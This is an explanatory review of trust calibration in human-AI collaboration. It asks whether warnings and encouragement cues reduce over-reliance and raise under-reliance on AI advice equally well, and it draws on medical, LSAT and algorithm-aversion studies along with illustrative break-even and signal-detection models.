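# Lowering over-trust and raising under-trust in AI: whether calibration cues work equally well in both directions

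## Over-trust, under-trust and what a calibration cue is meant to change

Trust calibration is the process by which a person's trust in an automated system comes to match how well the system performs. Some people overestimate a system and follow it into errors, while others underestimate it and reject good help. Researchers first described automation bias, the habit of following a machine against the evidence, in aviation, and now study it in doctors, students and office workers who take advice from AI. A calibration cue is a message or interface change that designers add to make users reconsider how much to rely on a system, such as a reminder that it makes errors. Researchers disagree about whether such cues raise trust that is too low as well as they lower trust that is too high.

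Researchers have measured examples of both mistakes in medicine. In a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and in 76.1% with the altered advice. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

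The opposite mistake appears in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening trial in which two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared the examinations that only one reader had flagged. When that reader was a radiologist, 263 of 1,858 women (14.2%) were recalled, and 9 of those recalled had cancer. When it was the AI, 86 of 1,886 (4.6%) were recalled, and 19 of those had cancer. Recalls based on the AI's flags alone therefore found about twice as many cancers, though there were about a third as many recalls. The figures don't show how many cancers were among the 1,800 AI flags that the discussion dismissed, but they suggest that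 the radiologists held the program to a stricter standard than they held each other.

Radiologists can also over-trust AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product, and made some of the suggestions wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that early results from the Swedish trial raised concerns that radiologists agreed too much with the program's wrong flags and too little with its right ones.

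### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief about how well an AI system will do a task, while reliance is accepting the system's advice or handing it the task. The two often rise and fall together, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes how they can differ. A person may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, or may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Questionnaire ratings of trust are therefore a poor guide to whether people use AI advice well.

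Misuse is relying on a system where it performs badly, such as in conditions it wasn't built for. Disuse is not using a system where it would have helped. Both terms describe patterns of use, but researchers studying how people respond to separate pieces of advice need something they can count. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI advice that a user accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right AI advice that the user rejects, so the same user can have high rates of both.

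Whether over-trust or distrust looks like the bigger problem can depend on how the percentages are calculated. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians judging the output of a reasoning model showed 27.4% over-reliance (67 cases) and 52.9% "AI aversion" (37 cases). The counts suggest that these percentages use a different base from the definitions above. 67 is 27.4% of about 245 and 37 is 52.9% of 70, which add up to about 315, the number of cases the paper gives for the other system it tested. If so, 27.4% of the outputs that the physicians *trusted* were wrong, and 52.9% of the outputs they *distrusted* were right. Under the definitions above, the physicians accepted about two thirds of the wrong outputs (67 of roughly 100) and rejected about a sixth of the right ones (37 of roughly 215), which looks like serious over-reliance.

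### How much trust is too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, start from the obvious test for miscalibrated trust, which compares the user's belief with the facts. They write $P_{auto}$ for the probability that the system does a task correctly and $P_{trust}$ for the user's estimate of that probability. Trust is too high if $P_{trust} > P_{auto}$ and too low if $P_{trust} < P_{auto}$.

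The trouble is that $P_{trust}$ is hard to measure. Okamura and Yamada get round this by bringing in the alternative, which is that the user does the task alone. Let $P_{man}$ be the probability that the user succeeds unaided, and $\hat{P}_{man}$ the user's own estimate of it (in effect, self-confidence). Then:

- Over-trust: $P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man}$ and $P_{man} > P_{auto}$. The user thinks the system is better than they are, although it is worse.
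- Under-trust: $P_{trust} < \hat{P}_{man}$ and $P_{man} < P_{auto}$. The user thinks the system is worse than they are, although it is better.

Someone who hands a task to an AI system presumably thinks the system will do it better, so an observer can infer the user's judgement from their behaviour. The observer still has to estimate whether the user or the system is actually better at the task.

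This definition excludes misjudgements that don't affect the user's choice. Suppose a drone checks roads for potholes, as in Okamura and Yamada's task, and is right 90% of the time in clear weather, while the user is right 75% of the time. A user who thinks the drone's accuracy is 95% overestimates it but is still right to hand over the inspection. If fog then lowers the drone's accuracy to 50% and the user still believes it is 95%, the overestimate leads to the wrong choice and counts as over-trust.

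Another user in the fog might know that the drone is right only half the time, but use it anyway because they think their own success rate is 40% when it is really 75%. Under the formula this is over-trust, even though the user's belief about the drone is accurate. They would learn nothing from a cue that warns them about the drone. They need one that shows them their own success rate is higher than they think.

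Okamura and Yamada argue that cues are needed because experience may not correct a user's miscalibrated trust. Trust changes in response to new evidence, but the user may have to behave differently before any new evidence arrives. For example, a person who never uses the system never sees it succeed. Most earlier designs displayed the system's reliability all the time. Okamura and Yamada instead proposed watching the user's choices and showing a "trust calibration cue" only when those choices indicated over-trust or under-trust.

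One of their cues was a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." This is a bare cue because it prompts the user to think again without giving a reason. A reasoned cue adds information about the specific case, such as which step in a diagnosis looks doubtful. Both are warning cues, meant to lower reliance. Encouragement cues are meant to raise it, and they can also be bare ("this system usually does better than people") or reasoned.

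### Two claims inside the asymmetry

Many researchers hold that cues work unequally in the two directions. This view combines two claims. The first is that warnings overshoot, making users less likely to accept wrong advice but also less likely to accept right advice, until they under-rely on the system. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found roughly this pattern with three ways of presenting a language model's advice. The second is that encouragement fails to persuade people who distrust a system, particularly if they have seen it make a mistake, a reaction psychologists call algorithm aversion.

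Either claim could be true without the other. If warnings overshoot but encouragement works well, a designer who has warned too strongly can easily repair the damage with reassurance, so the overshoot is a minor problem. If warnings remove only the bad reliance but encouragement does nothing, over-trust is easy to treat, and the designer's concern is to keep users from starting to distrust a good system. The pessimistic view that designers should hesitate before warning anyone depends on both claims being true.

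One view is that over-trust is harder to change than under-trust, because people keep following a system they believe in whatever warning appears beside it. A rival view is that the kind of cue matters more than its direction, so a cue that gives reasons can either lower over-trust or raise under-trust, while a cue without reasons will do neither well.

### Why less reliance is not better reliance

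A warning that lowers over-reliance sounds like an improvement, and a little arithmetic shows why it may not be. The numbers that follow are illustrative and come from no experiment. Take a task with two possible answers, so that whenever the user and the AI disagree exactly one of them is right, and consider 100 such disagreements, with the AI right in 70. (Where they agree, there is nothing to accept or reject.)

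If an AI gives correct advice on 70 of 100 decisions, a user who accepts 80% of its advice, right or wrong, gets 62 decisions right, 56 by following correct advice and 6 by overruling wrong advice. A blunt warning that cuts acceptance of all advice to 50% also cuts over-reliance from 80% to 50%, which would look like success in a study that measured only over-reliance. But the user now gets only 50 decisions right, 35 by following the AI and 15 by overruling it. A selective warning that cuts acceptance of wrong advice to 50%, but of correct advice only to 75%, raises the total to 67.5, with 52.5 from following the AI and 15 from overruling it.

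| Illustrative user | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Right answers, AI right in 70 of 100 | Right answers, AI right in 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 80% | 80% | 62 | 38 |
| Blunt warning | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Selective warning | 75% | 50% | 67.5 | 57.5 |
| Blunt encouragement | 90% | 90% | 66 | 34 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 70 | 30 |

The general rule takes two lines. Let $q$ be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, $\Delta_w$ the fall in acceptance of wrong advice, and $\Delta_r$ the fall in acceptance of right advice. Per disagreement, the warning gains $(1-q)\Delta_w$ right answers and loses $q\Delta_r$, so it helps only if

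$$\frac{\Delta_w}{\Delta_r} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $q = 0.7$, the threshold on the right-hand side is 2.33. The blunt warning lowers acceptance of wrong and right advice by 30 points each, a ratio of 1, so it does harm. The selective warning lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 30 points and of right advice by 5, a ratio of 6, so it helps. If the AI is right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, the threshold falls to 0.43, and the same blunt warning now raises the user's right answers from 38 to 50. An encouragement cue helps only if the rise in acceptance of right advice, divided by the rise in acceptance of wrong advice, exceeds the reciprocal of the earlier threshold, $(1-q)/q$.

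A blunt warning therefore helps exactly when $q$ is below one half. In a two-option task, this means the AI is less accurate than the user over the whole set of cases, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the comparison. Okamura and Yamada write this condition as $P_{man} > P_{auto}$. It also follows that a user who cannot tell good advice from bad should either accept all of it or reject all of it. In the example, accepting everything gives 70 right answers, more than even the selective warning does, so blind acceptance is not always the worst thing a user can do.

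The value $q$ is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, not its overall accuracy. If an AI is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 26 cases out of 100 and the AI is right in 18 of those, so $q$ is about 0.69. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold falls from 2.33 to 0.78 and the blunt warning becomes worth having.

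The selective warning and the blunt one differ in their effect on discrimination, the user's ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Discrimination is distinct from how much advice the user accepts overall, and it is easy to measure the amount and miss the discrimination. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, describes a sensible check in which someone talks to a radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a program that is 95% accurate. This catches a wrong amount of reliance, but it would not flag a colleague who accepts 95 of the 100, even if the five rejected results were all right and the five wrong ones were all accepted. Kottler thinks that telling radiologists the 95% figure is not enough, and wants them to know when the program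 fails, for example on scans where the patient moved.

In an experiment with chest X-rays, physicians received AI advice with either local explanations, which point to the relevant part of the image, or global ones, which describe more generally how the system reaches its conclusions. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that when the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations seem to have mostly increased how much physicians trusted the advice, whether or not it was correct.

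The break-even rule also affects how to interpret trials of warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating of three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so by itself it can change only how much advice a physician accepts. The traffic light varies by case, so it could help physicians distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. We cannot tell from a single overall score which of the two produced the improvement.

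The planted errors also make the test lenient. Suppose diagnosis is a choice between two options, and a physician is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. If half of the AI's advice is wrong, $q$ is 0.2 and a warning helps if its ratio is above 0.25, so even a completely blunt warning would pass. If the AI were right in 90% of cases, the ratio would have to be above 2.25 for the same physician.

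## The view that warnings reduce good reliance along with bad

When a note under a chatbot's answer says that the chatbot makes mistakes, the reader learns that some of its answers are wrong, but not whether this one is. The obvious response is to be more reluctant to accept any of them. If the reader can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, they become more reluctant to accept both, and the warning reduces useful reliance as fast as harmful reliance. This is the main argument that warnings reduce reliance too much.

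Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, makes the argument more exact. Suppose each piece of advice looks more or less convincing to the user, who accepts it if it clears a bar $c$. Let convincingness follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for wrong advice and on $d$ for right advice. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the user accepts right advice with probability $\Phi(d-c)$ and wrong advice with probability $\Phi(-c)$. The number $d$ measures discrimination. A general warning raises $c$ and leaves $d$ where it was. For a small rise in $c$, the fall in acceptance of wrong advice divided by the fall in acceptance of right advice is

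$$\frac{\Delta_w}{\Delta_r} = e^{d^2/2 - dc}.$$

If $d$ is 0, this ratio is 1 wherever the bar is, so a warning reduces good and bad reliance equally. If $d$ is above 0, the ratio shrinks as the bar rises, so each further step of warning removes more good reliance for every point of bad reliance. For example, if a user with $d = 1$ initially accepts 99% of right advice and 93% of wrong advice, a slight warning removes 7.4 points of bad reliance for every point of good. Once the user accepts only half of the wrong advice, the ratio has fallen to 1.6.

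If the AI is right in 70% of disagreements, the break-even ratio is 2.33, and this user reaches it while still accepting 64% of wrong advice. Any warning that lowers over-reliance below 64% reduces reliance too much.

### Three ways of presenting a language model's advice

Bo and colleagues ran an experiment that can test this argument, with 400 crowdworkers in the United States. Each participant answered two hard logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). They answered each question without help, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. A correct answer at either stage earned a small bonus. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every question and randomly chose which to show, so the LSAT advice was right about half the time.

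A control group saw a plain recommendation with an explanation. A second group saw the same text followed by a disclaimer asking them to verify the information because the model might not know their full context. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability in red or pink. The remaining participants got an implicit answer, which was either an argument for one of the LSAT options that didn't name the option or an estimate of the beans without the final calculation.

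Bo and colleagues measured reliance only where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. These are the results for the LSAT questions:

| Condition | Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | Right advice rejected (under-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and the implicit answer both cut over-reliance significantly. Under-reliance rose in both groups, but not significantly. The disclaimer did better, with over-reliance falling by 12 points and under-reliance by 5. Neither change is clearly significant alone ($p$ = .05 and .2), but the ratio of acceptance of right advice to acceptance of wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 ($p$ = .04). No other intervention improved that ratio significantly.

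In the model with the bar, the control group's figures imply a $d$ of about 0.26, which is very poor discrimination. If highlighting had only raised the bar, participants who accepted 38% of the wrong advice would have accepted 48% of the right advice. They accepted 52%, so highlighting did little besides make people more reluctant to accept advice. The same calculation predicts 54% for the disclaimer, but participants accepted 71% of the right advice, so they seem to have got better at telling good advice from bad.

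Of the three cues, the disclaimer was the most selective on the LSAT questions, which fits poorly with the view that warnings reduce good reliance along with bad. It is the only one that is strictly a general warning, so it should have been the least selective. Highlighting points to particular words, although a word can be improbable without being wrong. The implicit answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they can accept advice.

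The results from the jars give the view more support. Because participants could move their estimates part of the way towards the advice, Bo and colleagues measured how far each one moved and tried several cut-offs for what counts as reliance. If any movement counts, participants with the implicit answer followed helpful advice 67% of the time, against 91% in the control group, and unhelpful advice 57% of the time, against 85%. If they had simply become more reluctant to follow any advice, the expected figure for helpful advice would be 68%, almost the same as the observed 67%. If only near-complete adoption counts, highlighting cut acceptance of helpful advice from 47% to 30% and of unhelpful advice from 32% to 23%, so good reliance fell by nearly twice as many percentage points as bad.

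The disclaimer's advantage also disappeared with the jars. At the near-complete cut-off, participants who saw the disclaimer accepted less unhelpful advice (21%, down from 32%) but also less helpful advice (39%, down from 47%, though this second drop could be chance). The ratio between the two did not improve significantly at any cut-off.

The disclaimer may have helped with the LSAT questions but not with estimating the number of beans because participants could act on it only in the LSAT questions. A person can reread an argument to look for the flaw, but can't count beans hidden by other beans. Bo and colleagues suggest instead that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting advice, while the implicit answer required more arithmetic than many people thought the advice was worth. The time data fit their account a little better, since participants with the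 disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group did, which suggests they weren't checking it carefully.

The disclaimer result could also be luck. Bo and colleagues compared the acceptance ratio with the control group's twelve times, once on the LSAT and at three cut-offs on the jars for each of three interventions, and only the disclaimer result had a p-value below .05. Even if no intervention worked, twelve comparisons would produce about one such result in every two experiments by chance, though fewer distinct ones because the cut-offs overlap. The LSAT finding also depends on just two questions.

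Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale before and after the advice. On the LSAT questions, across all four groups, confidence rose more when people had made the wrong decision about the advice than when they had made the right one. When each group was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only for highlighting, which was designed to convey uncertainty. The disclaimer group again did better, since those who switched to the AI's answer gained less confidence when it was wrong. With the jars, only the implicit-answer group gained more confidence from correct decisions than from incorrect ones, and this didn't hold among the participants who had followed the advice.

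*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes the experiment as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That seems too strong, because all three interventions changed behaviour somewhere, though usually for good advice as well as bad. The paper's other conclusion, that friction can shift reliance broadly without improving discrimination, fits highlighting and the jars well, but not the disclaimer on the LSAT.

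### Whether the warnings paid

The LSAT figures are detailed enough to apply the break-even rule, with one adjustment. The questions have five options, so the participant and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, in which case rejecting the advice gains nothing. The adjusted rule therefore compares how often the advice could correct a participant who was wrong with how often it could mislead one who was right.

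Participants working alone were right on 36.0% of questions, and the advice was right on half. Bo and colleagues also report that if every participant had gone with whichever of the two was right, accuracy would have been 62.1%. The advice could therefore rescue participants on 26.1 questions in every 100. It follows that both were right on 23.9, which leaves 12.1 on which the advice could mislead them. (With the average acceptance rates, these counts imply a final accuracy of 46.8%, close to the 46.1% that participants reached.)

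The break-even ratio is 26.1 divided by 12.1, or about 2.2. Highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, a ratio of 1.3, which is below break-even, so participants gave about 1.5 fewer right answers per 100 questions. The implicit answer had a ratio of 2.4 and added 0.2 right answers per 100, a negligible gain, especially since participants had to spend longer on the advice. The disclaimer added about 2.8 because it improved decisions about both right and wrong advice.

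These estimates assume that an intervention lowered acceptance of wrong advice equally whether the participant's initial answer was right or wrong. The published figures don't show whether it did. The effects are also small, and Bo and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between any intervention and the control group. Still, the calculation shows how a cue can cut over-reliance by a third and leave people slightly worse off.

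### Warning users about an AI's confidence

Many AI systems display a confidence score with each answer, and these scores can be badly calibrated. An AI that claims 80% confidence on average but is right 70% of the time is overconfident. An obvious remedy is to tell users about the miscalibration, and two online experiments with 126 participants each tested the effect of doing so.

Participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, while people working alone averaged 65.1%. In each experiment, 42 people worked with an underconfident AI (average confidence 60%), 42 with a well-calibrated one (70%) and 42 with an overconfident one (80%). After ten practice photographs and a questionnaire about trust, participants judged 30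 more without feedback.

In the first experiment, the practice round gave participants no help, and they had difficulty detecting the AI's miscalibration. In the second, participants first read a statement that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an example of what that meant. They then practised, learning the right answer after each photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. Afterwards, most could identify their AI's type.

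Among people with the overconfident AI, this information reduced misuse, which the researchers measured as switching to a wrong answer from the AI. But it raised disuse, measured as not switching to a right answer, from 73.2% to 80.4%. Participants' final answers were 8.0 percentage points more accurate than their first answers, which was not significantly different from the improvement without the information.

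In the second experiment, the AI's answers were equally accurate in all three groups, yet people who had learned that its confidence was off trusted its predictions less and gained less from its advice. People's accuracy rose by 12.5 points with the well-calibrated AI, 8.0 with the overconfident one and 7.0 with the underconfident one.

The reasonable correction for the overconfident AI was to read "80%" as "70%". That is still better than the 65.1% that people averaged alone, so there was no reason to trust the AI's answers less than those of the well-calibrated one. Participants seem to have treated a fault in the scores as a fault in the answers, and their trust in the two was correlated (about 0.65). The underconfident AI is the clearest case, because users distrusted its answers even though the statement about it implied that they were better than its scores suggested.

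This suggests that a warning about one property of a system can lower trust in another property it never mentioned, which would be a second route to overshoot besides users' inability to tell good advice from bad. But the rise in disuse comes from comparing two separate experiments, and the second combined the statement about calibration with feedback on every practice photograph, so either could have caused the change. The break-even rule also can't settle whether the information did more good than harm, because the published rates don't seem to share a denominator. They would require an overall switching rate of 46%, which is impossible if people switched to 20% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

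Confidence scores can work as selective warnings when they are accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that expressed high, medium or low confidence. When high confidence accompanied right advice and low confidence accompanied wrong advice, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from participants' first answers to their final ones. When the labels were reversed, it rose by 2 points. The study also measured how far people rejected right advice, with values above 1 meaning that rejection was more common than acceptance. The value was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice.

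A low-confidence label applies to one answer, so it avoids the main defect of a general warning, which reduces reliance on good and bad advice alike. But users can't tell whether an answer deserves its label. They discard good advice when it is labeled low-confidence, so labels based on inaccurate confidence scores may cause the same under-reliance as general warnings.

### The parallel with warnings about misinformation

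Researchers who study false news have found a similar pattern. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts with fact-checks, tips for evaluating news or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false statements on a four-point scale. In the United States, coverage that raised alarm about misinformation without putting it in context lowered belief in true statements almost as much as in false ones (0.13 and 0.14 points). Fact-checks that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. But tips on spotting misinformation, which look most like a general warning, did not significantly reduce belief in true statements in either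 the United States or Poland. None of the effects were significant in Hong Kong, and in the United States, the only country with a follow-up, all of them had disappeared a week later. Hoes and colleagues point out that people see far more true news than false, so even a small loss of belief in true news may outweigh the benefit. The same reasoning applies to warnings about an AI that is usually right.

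### What carries over to a deployed system

The main objection to all this evidence is that the experimenters decided how often the AI was right. Bo and colleagues showed good and bad LSAT advice equally often and warn against reading their accuracy figures as a measure of realistic collaboration with GPT-4o. Fregosi and colleagues scripted their AI to be right on 10 of 20 puzzles and chose how many labels would mislead. In the city experiments, the researchers set the AI to be right 70% of the time. Under the break-even rule, a different choice could turn a harmful warning into a helpful one.

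The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify general warnings for accurate systems. Suppose the LSAT advice had been right 80% of the time, with participants still right on 36% of questions and their errors independent of the AI's. The advice could then correct them on about 51 questions in 100 and mislead them on about 7, so the break-even ratio would be 7.1. If acceptance rates changed by the same amounts as in the experiment, highlighting would reduce right answers by 5.9 per 100 questions and the implicit answer would reduce them by 2.7, while the disclaimer would still add 3.4. If the advice had been right only 20% of the time, all three would have helped.

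Highlighting can still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. In the 80% case, it would break even if accepting wrong advice did about 5.5 times as much harm. That ratio is plausible for some medical decisions, but much less so for help with an email. Bo and colleagues argue that designers should decide which error matters more in the setting where people will use the system.

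The acceptance rates may not carry over either. Bo and colleagues' participants answered four questions without feedback, so they had little chance to learn how good the advice was. Someone who has used an accurate system for months probably accepts more of its output. Under the model with the bar, a warning would then remove more bad reliance relative to the good reliance lost, but only slightly more if the user still can't tell good advice from bad. With the control group's $d$ of 0.26, a user who accepts 93% of wrong advice would have a ratio of about 1.5, far below 7.1.

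Participants also had to answer before they saw any advice. Bo and colleagues note that this is a kind of cognitive forcing, and that many real users will skip this step and go straight to the AI. Those users have no answer of their own, so there may be more over-reliance for a warning to reduce, but they may also be less able to judge when to heed the warning. The bonus scheme could have distorted reliance too, since unsure participants could raise their chance of winning something by giving a different second answer.

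Participants in the LSAT experiment also saw the disclaimer only a few times in about ten minutes, whereas a regular chatbot user may see the same line hundreds of times. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that such users may stop noticing it, or even take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. A disclaimer that users no longer notice can't cause overshoot or reduce over-reliance.

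## The view that encouragement rarely overcomes distrust of an AI that has erred

Many people who underuse an AI system have seen it make a mistake. This kind of algorithm aversion comes from direct experience, while an encouragement cue is only a claim that the system is better than they think.

### What seeing an algorithm err did

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each past student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful the student had been compared with classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model to predict the same outcome from the same facts.

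Participants fell into four groups. The first saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results, the second made their own predictions and then saw the true results, the third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

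The model was the better choice in every group. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, compared with 0.16 for people's own. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose their own predictions. Two later experiments used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, in which people's error was nearly twice the model's. Aversion to the model appeared there too, and also when the alternative was another participant's predictions.

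The size of the effect varied a lot. The published test statistics allow a comparison between people who saw both forecasters and people who never saw the model. The correlation between seeing the model and rejecting it was 0.38 in the first experiment, 0.23 when the alternative was another participant, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments. If we count only people who had seen the model do better, the four figures fall to 0.29, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.11, and the 0.09 could be chance ($p$ = .11). Aversion was weakest in the airline experiments, where the model's advantage was largest. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the first airline experiment with 1,036 people because similar studies they had run before it gave weaker results.

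Participants' beliefs are harder to explain than their choices. In the first experiment, people who had seen neither the model's performance nor their own expected the model to come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. Those who had seen both expected 37%. The real figure was about 18%, judging by the $1.78 that choosing the model would have earned on average from ten predictions. Seeing the errors brought people's beliefs closer to the truth, but they still thought the model was about twice as good as it was. They also rated it slightly above themselves (37% against 32%), yet most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human.

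Okamura and Yamada's test for under-trust assumes that people who do a task themselves think they are better at it than the system, but on average these participants didn't. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and a human forecaster chose the human, particularly after seeing the model perform. A system seems to need a clear lead before people will choose it over their own judgement or someone else's.

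This is a problem for encouragement cues that tell users how accurate a system is. In the first experiment, an honest figure would have lowered people's opinion of the model. The gap between expectation and performance was even wider in the larger airline experiment, where people who had seen nothing expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly, and it placed 6. Kim and Song, cited by the psychologists Vicente and Matute, found that telling people how well an AI performed lowered their trust in it, even when the message presented the figure positively, as 80% accuracy. High expectations may explain this too, since someone who assumed the AI was nearly perfect would learn that it fails one time in five.

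### What has raised use

The best-supported remedy is to let people change the algorithm's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use either the model's predictions unchanged or only their own, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions.

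People needed very little control over a model to become more willing to use it. In a second experiment with 816 participants, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust, while 68% chose one they could adjust by just two percentiles. Raising the limit to five or ten percentiles increased the share to only 71%. Participants who could adjust the model also made smaller errors overall, because more of them used it.

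Gains of 21 to 44 percentage points are large, but they don't show that encouragement works. The participants had read that the model was imperfect but had not seen it make mistakes. The option to adjust also seems to have raised reliance without raising trust, since Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups in confidence in the model or estimates of its accuracy.

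A third experiment, with 818 participants, tested whether people would stay with the model after feedback. For ten predictions, some had to use the model's output unchanged, some could adjust it by up to ten percentiles, and some could use it as much or as little as they liked. They then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more predictions. In every group, more than 80% chose to keep using the model in some form, usually with adjustments. Of those who had been able to adjust it, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Those who had been able to adjust the model also thought better of it relative to themselves.

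That last result suggests that control can raise trust after some experience. However, participants who had to use the model unchanged made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they never saw how bad their own would have been. In the second round, everyone could also choose an adjustable version or their own judgement, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have abandoned the model in an all-or-nothing choice.

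Adjusting the model did little harm to accuracy if the limit was tight. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used it unchanged (18.2). People who chose to use it freely were off by 20.3, and people who relied only on themselves by 24.5. People chose their own methods, so part of the difference may reflect who chose each one.

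Another possible remedy, which Dietvorst and colleagues suggested but did not test, is to convince users that models can learn. In their 2015 experiments, participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, with averages between 3.7 and 3.9 on a five-point scale where 3 meant no difference.

Performance feedback is a doubtful remedy because it produced the aversion. Across the 2015 experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. The aversion arose even though participants had read that the model was sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts", which is close to a bare encouragement cue. Every group read this praise, so we can't tell whether aversion would have been stronger without it.

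### A model of trust after a failure

One explanation for lasting distrust is that failures count for more than successes. A simple model shows what would follow. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from fitting it to data. Let trust $T$ lie between 0 and 1. After each success it rises by $a(1-T)$, and after each failure it falls by $bT$. If the system succeeds with probability $r$, the expected rise and the expected fall cancel when $ra(1-T) = (1-r)bT$, so trust settles around

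$$T^* = \frac{ra}{ra + (1-r)b}.$$

If successes and failures have equal weight ($a = b$), trust settles at the system's success rate, $r$, which is perfect calibration. If failures weigh three times as much ($b = 3a$), trust in a system that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and trust in one that succeeds 70% of the time settles at 0.44. The user permanently underrates the system despite seeing every result. For trust to settle at 0.9, the system would have to succeed about 96% of the time.

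Recovery is also slow. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, one failure lowers trust from 0.75 to 0.525, and it takes about six successes in a row to restore it. A system that is right 90% of the time has a 53% chance of six successes in a row, so nearly half the time another failure comes first.

Suppose an encouragement cue now raises trust by 0.1. On average, each use of the system closes 12% of the gap between current trust and 0.75, so half of the boost disappears within five or six uses. The effect of a warning would fade at the same rate. A message would have a lasting effect only if it changed how the user responds to later results. For example, it could lower $b$ by persuading them that a failure had a cause that won't recur.

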